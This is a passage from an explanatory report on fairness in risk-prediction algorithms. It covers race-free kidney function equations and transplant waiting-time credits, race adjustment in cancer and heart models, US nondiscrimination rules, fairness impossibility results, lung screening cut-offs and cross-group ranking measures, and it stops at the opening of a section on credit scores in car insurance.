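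In an interrupted time series, another event in the same month can look like an effect of the policy. The pattern of results makes that less likely here. ConsultantLive reports that transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. Living donors usually give to someone they know, so waiting time should make little difference to those transplants. Lyden and colleagues had already found a rise in deceased-donor transplants among Black candidates but not among others, after adjusting for age, insurance, diagnosis and other characteristics. Deaths on the waiting list were falling in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

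The credits do not increase the supply of kidneys, so other candidates would probably wait longer. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If the supply had been fixed, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for them would have meant about 2.3 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that the findings suggest no harm to other groups. This may be too optimistic, since the overall transplant rate rose during the period and other candidates might have gained more without the policy. The lack of a statistically significant change also doesn't prove that there was no change.

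### Why most Black candidates received no credit

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. A separate analysis described by the University of Colorado's medical campus found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received one in the year after the order. Some of the other candidates probably lost no time, for example because they started dialysis before a race-based estimate could delay them. Others may have lost time that their hospital could not document.

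Obayemi and colleagues studied waiting-time credits at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois. The waiting-list system identified 274 Black patients there as possible candidates for a credit. Of these, 109 received one, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a range of one month to 21 years. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The remaining 104 (38%) had no qualifying laboratory results in the hospital's records.

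People with kidney disease have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and transplant centers often can't see the results. At Northwestern, the most common proof was the estimate from the day a patient joined the list. Patients who received no credit were more likely to have only test results from their time on dialysis, which come too late to show when their estimated kidney function first fell to 20. Some patients have no earlier tests because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed.

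A patient therefore qualifies only if they were delayed and have a history of medical care. Counts of diagnosed illnesses have the same weakness, because they also depend on past care. In Northwestern's data, patients with and without credits did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighborhood deprivation, so the data do not show that the poorest patients were less likely to get credits. But with only 274 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

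The share of patients who get credits also depends on how thoroughly a hospital searches for evidence. Two other single-hospital studies that Obayemi and colleagues cite found that 26% and 54% of potentially eligible patients got credits. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some centers may have had more resources to search old records. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a proposal to make programs write down which sources they will check and tell every candidate whether they found evidence. Several of the network's committees objected to the part that would require programs to go back and notify everyone registered since January 2024.

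Even a perfect search would find only patients who had joined the waiting list. The high estimates could also have delayed referral to a kidney specialist or a transplant center, and the order does not help people who died or became too ill for surgery before anyone referred them.

### Was the multiplier wrong?

Coots and colleagues dispute the order's premise that the old equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function. They argue that the developers included race to calibrate the estimates against directly measured GFR across groups, and that the results were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients. If Black patients have a higher GFR on average than non-Black patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex, an equation that omits race will make them look sicker than they are.

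If this is right, the woman in the example probably had a GFR closer to 24 than to 20 in January 2016. In that case, she qualified at about the same stage of disease as a White patient would have, and the credit put her ahead of people who were equally ill. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want more equal rates of transplantation, even if that means treating a healthier Black patient before a sicker White one, but they want that trade-off made openly. They also warn about effects beyond transplantation, because doctors use the same estimate to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs. When some hospitals began to report the non-Black value for everyone, diagnoses among Black adults rose slightly. If the lower estimates are wrong, some of those patients may get treatment they do not need.

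Those who removed race reply that the evidence for the multiplier was poor. It came partly from studies with few Black participants, and Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle mass a misconception. UNOS cites researchers and medical societies who found that the adjusted formulas can overestimate Black patients' kidney function. Another objection is that race is a social category, and a yes-or-no box treats people with very different ancestry and circumstances as if they were alike.

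The objection to the race box is a good reason to look for a better input, but it does not show which way the estimates were wrong, since the adjustments for age and sex are also averages that fit some people badly. The high rates of kidney failure and low rates of transplantation among Black Americans do not show this either, because they would be unjust even if every estimate were exact. Khazanchi's study does not settle it, because waiting-time credits would move Black candidates up the list whether the multiplier was right or wrong. The relevant test is to compare the estimates with measured GFR, and the research that Coots and colleagues cite for the underestimates also produced the revised equations. Coots and colleagues seem to have the better case on the narrow question of average accuracy.

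But GFR may be an imperfect measure of who needs a transplant, much as cost was an imperfect measure of who needed extra care. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to experience kidney failure. If this is partly because their disease advances faster after GFR falls to 20, then patients with equal GFRs do not have equal need, and Black patients would still begin accruing waiting time too late even if GFR estimates were perfectly calibrated.

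Adding a blood test for cystatin C avoids much of the dispute. The kidneys clear this protein from the blood, as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle. When developers added it to the equation in 2012, the race multiplier fell from 16% to 8%. Coots and colleagues report that a newer version, which uses cystatin C in place of race, is approximately calibrated for both groups. Race had been compensating for something that creatinine could not measure and that cystatin C measures better. The 2022 ban allows this equation but does not require it, so a hospital can still comply by using creatinine alone.

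### Race in other medical models

Removing race from the kidney equation brought more Black patients within the cut-off. In other models, removing it has the opposite effect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give an example from colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*.

The data covered 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centers in the southeastern United States. A family history of colorectal cancer is a known risk factor. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than White participants, but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say that they didn't know. This suggests that many Black participants had an unrecorded family history. A "no" in the records was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for White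 participants.

The researchers fitted two models of the ten-year risk of cancer. The first left out race, so family history had the same weight for everyone, and reporting one multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26. The second included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ between groups. A reported family history then multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants but by only 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

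Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample and had a higher cancer rate, but they were only 66.1% of the people in the top half of predicted risk under the race-blind model. Under the race-adjusted model, they were 74.4%. The adjusted model was also better calibrated, since the race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The adjusted model ranked people only slightly better, with an overall AUC of 0.613 instead of 0.606. Poor records probably explain only part of the shift between models, because race may also have captured differences in screening and access to care.

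Adding race to a model can also harm Black patients. If a model predicts cost from the number of illnesses, adding race makes it more accurate by lowering the scores of Black patients, who receive less care. Coots and colleagues describe a similar concern about an American Heart Association score that helps hospitals decide which heart failure patients get intensive care. The score includes race and assigns Black patients a lower risk of dying because their risk was lower in the original data, possibly because they had unusually good access to cardiologists. In a hospital whose Black patients lack that access, the score could underestimate their risk.

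The association also left race out of its PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. Doctors can use them to decide who should take statins or blood pressure drugs. PREVENT replaced equations that included race, and instead uses a measure of social deprivation by zip code, which captures some of the same differences in risk. Its developers report that the predictions are well calibrated for Black patients.

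Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that the change would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for these drugs, including a larger share of Black than of White adults. Losing eligibility would not necessarily harm them. The old equations overestimated risk in every racial group, partly because smoking had declined and care had improved. Most of the people affected are also close to the cut-off, where a drug's expected benefit is only slightly greater than its harm.

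The researchers tested that last argument on diabetes screening. Using survey data on about 18,000 people, they built one model from age and body mass index and another that added race. The model without race was badly miscalibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. But both models gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and in a simplified calculation of costs and benefits, adding race improved the overall result by only 0.2%. The researchers leave open whether such a small gain is worth the risk of encouraging the belief that races differ biologically.

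That reasoning doesn't apply to transplants, where the cut-off is not the point where benefit and harm are equal. A patient with an eGFR of 21 would benefit from a kidney almost as much as one with an eGFR of 20, but can lose months or years of waiting time because of the difference.

### The federal rule on decision tools

The rule under Section 1557, which the health department issued in 2024, covers all these models when a provider that receives federal funds uses them. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) gives the text of the relevant provision, 45 CFR 92.210. It defines a "patient care decision support tool" as any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, so an equation on a paper chart counts as well as an AI system. The provision has three parts:

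- Providers and insurers must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of those characteristics.
- For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first part took effect in July 2024 and the other two on May 1, 2025. None of them bans race as an input. The HHS Office for Civil Rights uses the kidney equation as an example in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to providers. A hospital that keeps the race-adjusted version must try to ensure that Black patients do not get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if the doctor had selected "non-Black". It can instead switch to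 an equation without race. The office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice, and will generally scrutinize the use of race more closely than the use of age, which more often has a clinical justification.

The duties to search for tools and reduce their risks depend on a model's inputs, but in the cases so far, inputs have been a poor guide to harm. The hospital's cost score did not use race, so race would not trigger those duties. The race-adjusted cancer model would trigger them, although it flagged more Black patients and predicted their risk more accurately. Only the general prohibition in the first part could apply to the cost score's racial bias.

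The provision was still in the federal regulations in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, and the department has promised to keep enforcing the protections on race, age and disability. It is less certain how actively it will do so. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that HHS had removed several of its online compliance guides and reorganized its staff.

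In 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule that ended its use of disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Section 1557 borrows its prohibition on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the department may now find it harder to act against a tool like the cost score, which does not include race. But a formula that multiplies the result for Black patients explicitly treats them differently, so a complaint about it need not rely on disparate impact. In one such case, a Black veteran may proceed with a Title VI claim that UNOS delayed his transplant by inflating his kidney function scores (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026).

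## Lung cancer screening: why measures of fairness conflict

A risk score can accurately predict the right outcome for every group and still produce unequal selection rates and error rates. In lung cancer screening, for example, doctors who apply one cut-off to everyone recommend scans to a larger share of some racial groups than of others, and they miss a larger share of some groups' cancers. Using a different cut-off for each group can remove either inequality, but then some people get scans likely to do them more harm than good, and others miss worthwhile scans.

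### Who qualifies at a risk of 2%

Lung cancer kills more people in the United States than any other cancer, and Black men have higher rates of it than men in any other racial group. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening guidelines, recommends a yearly low-dose CT scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (a pack a day for 20 years, or the equivalent) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Risk models give a more individualized estimate of cancer risk, and the American Thoracic Society recommends using them alongside the guidelines.

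Coots and colleagues applied one such model, the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, which uses race as an input, to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial. The trial accepted only people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years, so the results do not describe the whole population (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*). The table shows the results at the recommended cut-off of 2%, then the cut-offs that would make the groups equal.

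| Group | Share above 2% | False negative rate at 2% | Cut-off for equal selection rates | Cut-off for equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

To recommend scans to 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off for Asian and Hispanic participants and raise it for Black participants. The 12% of Black participants with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. About a quarter of Asian and Hispanic participants would gain a scan whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. At a risk of 1.2%, doctors scan about 83 people for each one with cancer, compared with 50 at the recommended cut-off. Equalizing the rates would harm only the three minority groups, because nothing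 would change for White participants.

If the false negative rates were equalized at about 15%, doctors would miss fewer Hispanic people with cancer (15% instead of 44%) but more Black people with cancer (15% instead of 10%). Many Hispanic and Asian people without cancer would also get needless scans. The rates for the smaller groups are probably imprecise, because only four of the 581 scans with cancer in the part of the trial's data that Gaur and colleagues analyzed came from Hispanic participants, and six from Asian participants.

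Which groups lose out depends on the disease. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison for diabetes, where the recommended cut-off for a blood test is a risk of 1.5%. White patients were the least likely to exceed it (76%) and Asian patients the most likely (93%). To test 85% of each group, doctors would need to lower the cut-off to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients, so some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

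Critics of the Task Force's smoking criteria have a stronger complaint about error rates. Studies cited by Coots and colleagues found that the criteria miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people, so some researchers want to lower the smoking requirement. Coots and colleagues object that this argument ignores differences in how risk is distributed. But pack-years are not a calibrated estimate of risk. If Black smokers develop cancer after smoking less, a uniform requirement of 20 pack-years excludes Black people whose risk is as high as that of White people who qualify. The table supports this reading, because Black participants have the lowest false negative rate of any group when the same cut-off on estimated risk applies to everyone. The unequal error rates therefore seem to be evidence of a real fault in the smoking criteria, though a better estimate of risk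 would fix it without any need to equalize error rates.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an equation that holds for any group at any cut-off:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

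The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the score flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the score wrongly flags *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 10%. In the first group, 300 people have the outcome. The score flags 180 of them and 180 of the 700 people without it, a false positive rate of 25.7%. In the second group, the score flags 60 of the 100 people with the outcome and 60 of the 900 without it, a false positive rate of 6.7%. To raise that rate to 25.7% with the same FNR, the score would have to flag 231 people without the outcome. Its PPV in the second group would then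 fall to about 21%, so a flagged person there would have about a one-in-five chance of the outcome, compared with one in two in the first group.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. The equation shows how both statements can be true. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants. The actual difference was larger because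 the score also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Equal PPVs are not quite the same as calibration within groups. The invented hiring scores at the start of this report are perfectly calibrated, but 52.9% of the rejected applicants in group A and 53.9% of those in group B would have left the job. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

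- Calibration within groups, in the strict sense that the share of people with the outcome equals the score.
- The same average score in both groups for people with the outcome.
- The same average score in both groups for people without the outcome.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or if it predicts every outcome perfectly. The reason is that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If *y* is the average score of people with the outcome and *x* that of people without it, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which gives

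*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1, and everyone else has a score of 0. In the hiring example, where predictions are imperfect, applicants who would stay have an average score of 31% in group A and 37% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including a doctor's or judge's own estimates, so abandoning statistical models would not avoid the conflict.

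### The case for a common cut-off

The theorem does not determine which condition to give up. Coots and colleagues argue that when there are enough scans for everyone who needs one, doctors should estimate each person's risk accurately and apply the same cut-off to everyone. They judge a rule by its effects on patients, an approach they call consequentialist, and see little value in comparing selection or error rates in this setting.

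The argument starts from the fact that the best cut-off depends on the consequences of a decision and not on the base rate of the patient's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the simple calculation of benefit and harm to cover all four possible results of a decision. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct decision and *c* the cost of a mistake. In screening, a true positive (TP) is a scan for someone with cancer and a true negative (TN) is no scan for someone without it. A false positive (FP) is a needless scan and a false negative (FN) is a missed cancer. The scan is worthwhile when the risk is at least

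(*b*<sub>TN</sub> + *c*<sub>FP</sub>) / (*b*<sub>TN</sub> + *b*<sub>TP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub> + *c*<sub>FP</sub>).

If these values are the same for everyone, so is the cut-off. Any other rule gives some people a worse decision than the available information allows.

Error rates, by contrast, depend heavily on people far from the cut-off. In the worked example with a base rate of 30%, suppose 700 more people join the group, none of whom has the outcome or a score high enough to be flagged. The false positive rate halves, from 25.7% to 12.9%, although nobody's treatment has changed. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A test for unequal treatment should focus on the margin, where decisions change, but error rates average over everyone on one side of it.

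Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a developer can equalize false positive rates by making a score worse. They used the Broward County data to build a model of violent reoffending, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The model had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, who were rearrested for violence at a higher rate. They then blurred the scores of Black defendants by replacing high and low scores with their average. This moved many Black defendants below the cut-off, but the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

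Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed measures. Kleinberg and colleagues take the conditions more seriously, describing each as a natural idea of what a fair score should do. A Hispanic person with lung cancer might agree with them, because in the lung cancer data screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease, compared with 13% of White people. That difference is hard to dismiss, but finding those cancers by lowering the cut-off would mean scanning many people who are more likely to be harmed by the scan than helped, and most of them would also be Hispanic. A better response to the high miss rate is to look for inputs that would identify more of the Hispanic people who have cancer.

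A common cut-off is fair in this sense only if the score is calibrated within groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) equates using miscalibrated scores with using the wrong cut-offs, as part of a philosophical argument against equal false positive rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the problem with the diabetes model mentioned earlier, which leaves out race. The model gives a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, below the cut-off of 1.5%, but nearly 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It gives a slim 40-year-old White patient a risk of 1.9%, although the true figure for similar patients is 1.3%. By applying the same cut-off to both, the clinic tests the White patient, whose risk is lower, and does not test the Asian patient.

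### Objections to a common cut-off

Calibrated scores can conceal deliberate discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone with more than a 15% risk of default. In one neighborhood, half the residents have a risk of 5% and the other half 35%. If the bank looks only at the neighborhood, it gives everyone there a score of 20% and rejects them all. The score is calibrated, since 20% of the residents would default, but the bank could have used incomes or debts to identify the half who are good customers. If Black applicants mostly live in such neighborhoods, the bank can reject most of them and defend itself by showing that its scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who give a version of this example, compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. An investigator could detect the discrimination by asking what information the bank ignored,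 or by checking how well the score ranks people within each group. Among residents of this neighborhood, the score's AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A model can also be less accurate for one group without any such intent. Gaur and colleagues tested two deep-learning models that estimate cancer risk from the scan itself, using 5,911 scans from the same trial. They set the cut-off so that 90% of scans without cancer fell below it. One model, Venkadesh21, detected 69% of the cancers in White participants' scans but only 39% in Black participants' scans. Base rates probably do not explain the difference, because cancer was more common in Black participants' scans (15% against 10%), which would normally lower their false negative rate. The clinical risk factors that the researchers could check did not explain it either. The 39% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23%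 to 59%) because only 28 scans from Black participants showed cancer. The other model, Sybil, ranked women's scans more accurately than men's, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.81. Even people who do not think equal error rates should be the goal can use these comparisons to identify a model that needs investigation.

Another objection is that the benefits and harms of screening differ between people. A frail older patient has fewer years to gain from early treatment than a healthy 55-year-old and faces more danger from surgery, so a 2% risk of cancer may justify a scan only for the 55-year-old. One lung cancer model therefore predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. But Black Americans live shorter lives on average than White Americans, which researchers attribute to factors such as income and geography. Critics worry that the model would give Black patients lower priority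 because of social disadvantage, a possible case of label bias.

Group-specific cut-offs may be right if benefits or harms differ systematically between groups. Some medical proposals appear to set different cut-offs for different groups but actually apply the same risk cut-off to everyone. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that mammograms in the United States should start ten years earlier for Black patients than for White patients to achieve similar detection rates. Age is only a rough indicator of risk. If Black women reach a given risk of breast cancer at a younger age than White women, a single starting age means that they begin screening at a higher risk. The paper makes similar points about body mass index, which measures obesity less well in some ethnic groups, and about fetal growth. Danish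 doctors compare all babies with Scandinavian norms, which can make a healthy baby of Southeast Asian descent appear too small and lead to needless monitoring.

Setting different cut-offs for different groups on a calibrated risk score needs a stronger justification, because it treats people differently even when they are equally likely to be ill. US law bars employers from using different cut-offs for different races on hiring tests.

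### When there are not enough places

The argument for a common cut-off is weaker when screening places are scarce. Coots and colleagues treat lung cancer screening as unlimited, but Gaur and colleagues warn of a shortage of radiologists to read the scans. If a hospital can scan only half of the people whose risk is above 2%, its capacity determines the cut-off, and some people who would benefit have to go without screening. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports that in tests on several datasets, the best cut-off was often at or near the limit set by capacity.

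Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simulation about free rides to court, which help people avoid arrest for missing a hearing. Their simulated city has $10,000 to spend on rides, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents with court dates. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city tries to maximize the number of additional people who get to court, it gets 730 more people there, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it reserves half of the rides for Black residents, it gets 710 more people there. The researchers say that neither policy is uniquely correct. Many people would probably accept only 20 fewer appearances in exchange for an equal split of the rides.

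The loss can be much greater when a hospital knows more about one group than another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies a requirement called equal opportunity, under which people with the outcome should have the same chance of getting a place whatever their group. This is the same as requiring equal false negative rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 sick people and that a clinic has 20 places. In the group with good medical records, doctors can identify 20 patients who are certainly sick. In the group with poor records, they cannot tell who is more likely to be sick, so each patient has a 10% chance.

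To help as many sick people as possible, the clinic would give all 20 places to the group with good records. All 20 recipients would be sick, but nobody in the other group would get help. Equal opportunity would require the clinic to give about 18 of the 20 places to the group with poor records, because it needs ten places there to reach one sick person. On average, it would then help fewer than four sick people in total.

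Bachmat and Livni Navon define the price of fairness as the number of sick people the clinic could help without the requirement, divided by the number it can help under the requirement. In the example, this ratio is 5.5. If only 1% of patients were sick, and the groups were large enough for doctors still to find 20 certain cases, the ratio would be about 50. The researchers prove that it has no upper limit.

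They propose two alternatives with a limited price. Proportional fairness maximizes the product of the groups' benefits, which is zero if any group gets no benefit. In the example, the clinic would give each group ten places and help 11 sick people on average, so the price would fall to 1.8. The other alternative modifies equal opportunity to count only the sick people the clinic could have reached by giving every place to their group. That number is 20 in the group with good records and two in the other, so this rule also divides the places equally in the example. Both rules still give up nine correct placements because of poor records, so the clinic would gain more from improving the records. Missing information of this kind is common, as the data on family history of colorectal cancer showed.

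*Operationalizing Fairness* also reports that strict parity rules performed badly when capacity was tight. A rule meant to equalize both error rates found about 25% of cases, no better than a lottery for the available places. A rule meant to equalize selection rates found as few as 0.6% of cases in a diabetes dataset, probably because of how the researchers implemented it. A hospital with room for a quarter of its patients could equalize selection rates by taking the riskiest quarter of each group, and it would find more than a quarter of the cases if the score were at all informative.

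### Comparing rankings across groups

The earlier comparison of men and women in the Framingham data used a measure that Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group AUC, or xAUC. Call people with the outcome cases and people without it non-cases. Then xAUC(A, B) is the chance that a random case from group A has a higher score than a random non-case from group B:

xAUC(A, B) = Pr[*R* of a group A case > *R* of a group B non-case].

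To find xAUC(B, A), one compares group B's cases with group A's non-cases. The difference between the two is the xAUC disparity.

A small invented example shows what ordinary AUCs can miss.

| | Scores of cases | Scores of non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.3, 0.2 |

Within each group, every case has a higher score than every non-case, so both AUCs are 1. Every group A case also outranks every group B non-case, so xAUC(A, B) is 1. But the score correctly orders only one of the four pairs of a group B case and a group A non-case (0.55 against 0.5), so xAUC(B, A) is 0.25. If a clinic had three places and filled them by score, it would give one to a healthy person from group A and none to the two sick people in group B.

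Besides the Framingham heart data, Kallus and Zhou tested models on the COMPAS data, German credit records and a US dataset for predicting income. In the table, a case is a person with the favorable outcome (not reoffending, repaying a loan or earning more than $50,000). The xAUC in each row is how often a case from that row's group outranks a non-case from the other group.

| Data | Group | AUC within the group | xAUC |
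|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black | 0.737 | 0.604 |
| | White | 0.701 | 0.813 |
| German credit | Under 25 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| | 25 and over | 0.788 | 0.802 |
| US income | Black | 0.923 | 0.865 |
| | White | 0.898 | 0.944 |

In the COMPAS and income data, the models were slightly more accurate within the Black group, but Black people did worse in comparisons across groups. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was ranked as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offense 60% of the time, while a white defendant who did not reoffend was ranked as safer than a Black defendant who committed a violent offense 81% of the time. A different method, designed for ranking, gave similar results. The difference in the German data is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

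Kallus and Zhou also used balanced xAUCs, which compare each group's cases with non-cases from both groups, and each group's non-cases with cases from both groups. In the COMPAS data, the score ranked a random non-reoffender as safer than a Black violent reoffender 77% of the time, but safer than a white one only 64% of the time. The gap between Black and white non-reoffenders was smaller. Kallus and Zhou conclude that much of the disparity came from giving white reoffenders risk scores that were too low.

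However, an xAUC disparity does not necessarily mean that a score is inaccurate. The invented hiring scores are perfectly calibrated, but a group B applicant who would leave outranks a group A applicant who would stay 79% of the time, while a group A applicant who would leave outranks a group B applicant who would stay only 70% of the time. Group B has the higher base rate, so its calibrated scores are higher on average, both for applicants who would leave and for those who would stay. Equal xAUCs therefore conflict with calibration for much the same reason as equal error rates do. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that treating the disparity as wrong when base rates differ assumes that each group's cases and non-cases should face similar risks of misranking.

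Kallus and Zhou also tried to remove the disparity by transforming one group's scores without changing the order within the group. In the COMPAS data, this brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the method treats people differently because of their group and would worsen the calibration of scores that were roughly calibrated. Kallus and Zhou present the xAUC as a way to diagnose problems and doubt that such adjustments are generally appropriate.

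### Newer ranking measures

Researchers have since built similar comparisons into model training. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires every AUC, within and between groups, to be close to the overall AUC, and considers what happens when records of group membership contain errors. *FairPOT* (2025) measures unfairness as the absolute difference between the two xAUCs and lets the developer choose how much of it to accept in exchange for accuracy.

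These measures count every pair of a case and a non-case, including pairs near the bottom of the list, where nobody will get a place. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) compares groups only within the top *K* positions, for uses such as sending aid to the *K* areas hit hardest by a disaster. This works better when the number of places is fixed, but the result depends on *K*, so a ranking that seems fair with 20 places may not seem fair with 50.

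Many medical models predict when an event will happen as well as whether it will. Some patients leave a study before anything happens to them, and the researchers know only that they were well until then. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, adapt the xAUC to such data. Their measure, the xCI, compares a person from one group with a person from another who has the event later, and gives the chance that the person with the earlier event has the higher score:

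xCI(A, B) = Pr[*R*<sub>*i*</sub> > *R*<sub>*j*</sub> | *T*<sub>*i*</sub> < *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *i* in A, *j* in B],

where *T* is the time until the event. The researchers use only pairs for which the records show who had the event first, and they weight these pairs to correct for people who left early. They prove that the standard measure of accuracy for such models, the concordance index, is an average of the xCIs, weighted by the number of usable pairs. If members of group A rarely have the event before members of group B, those pairs count for little, so a model can rank them badly and still have a good overall result.

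Wang and colleagues trained three models to predict strokes, using data from three long-running US heart studies. In the most accurate model, the measure was 0.72 within the Black group and 0.75 within the White group. In pairs of one Black and one White participant, the model ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black participant had the earlier stroke, but only 62% of the time when the White participant did. If doctors used this ranking to fill a few places in a prevention program, White people at high risk would be more likely to miss out on a place. As in the hiring example, part of the gap could come from a difference in base rates.

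They also tested the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations on about 20,000 patients. The equations ranked women relative to other women more accurately than men relative to other men (0.83 versus 0.75). In pairs of one man and one woman, they were more accurate when the man had the earlier event than when the woman did (0.82 versus 0.76). Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern with a different model in the Framingham data.

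Leaving out the protected attribute sometimes closes the gap. In data on deaths among 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county, researchers compared risk scores in pairs of one man and one woman. A model that included sex gave the higher score to the person who died first 80% of the time when that was the man, but only 43% of the time when it was the woman. Without sex as an input, the figures were 64% and 63%, and accuracy within each sex hardly changed. When the researchers altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they indicated sex more strongly, the figures for the model without sex became 77% and 46%, so most of the gap returned.

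With four groups there are 16 xCIs to compare, and Wang and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest. They recommend the xCI mainly for waiting lists, referrals and other scarce resources. When a cheap service is available to everyone who qualifies, they consider calibration and error rates at the cut-off more informative. Cross-group rankings also don't measure whether predicted risks are too high or too low. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, the xAUC and xCI would stay the same, but many more people would exceed the 2% cut-off for a lung scan.

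## Credit history in car insurance: risk factor or stand-in for race

Many US car insurers use customers' credit history to help set premiums. Black and Hispanic drivers have worse credit records on average than White drivers, so the practice tends to raise their premiums. Insurers defend it because credit history predicts claims. Critics suspect it predicts them partly by standing in for race, which insurers' models leave out. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to test this. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that little of the effect on Black and Hispanic drivers came from the score standing in for race, but the score still raised the predicted cost of Black drivers by 10% on average.

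### How credit history becomes a premium

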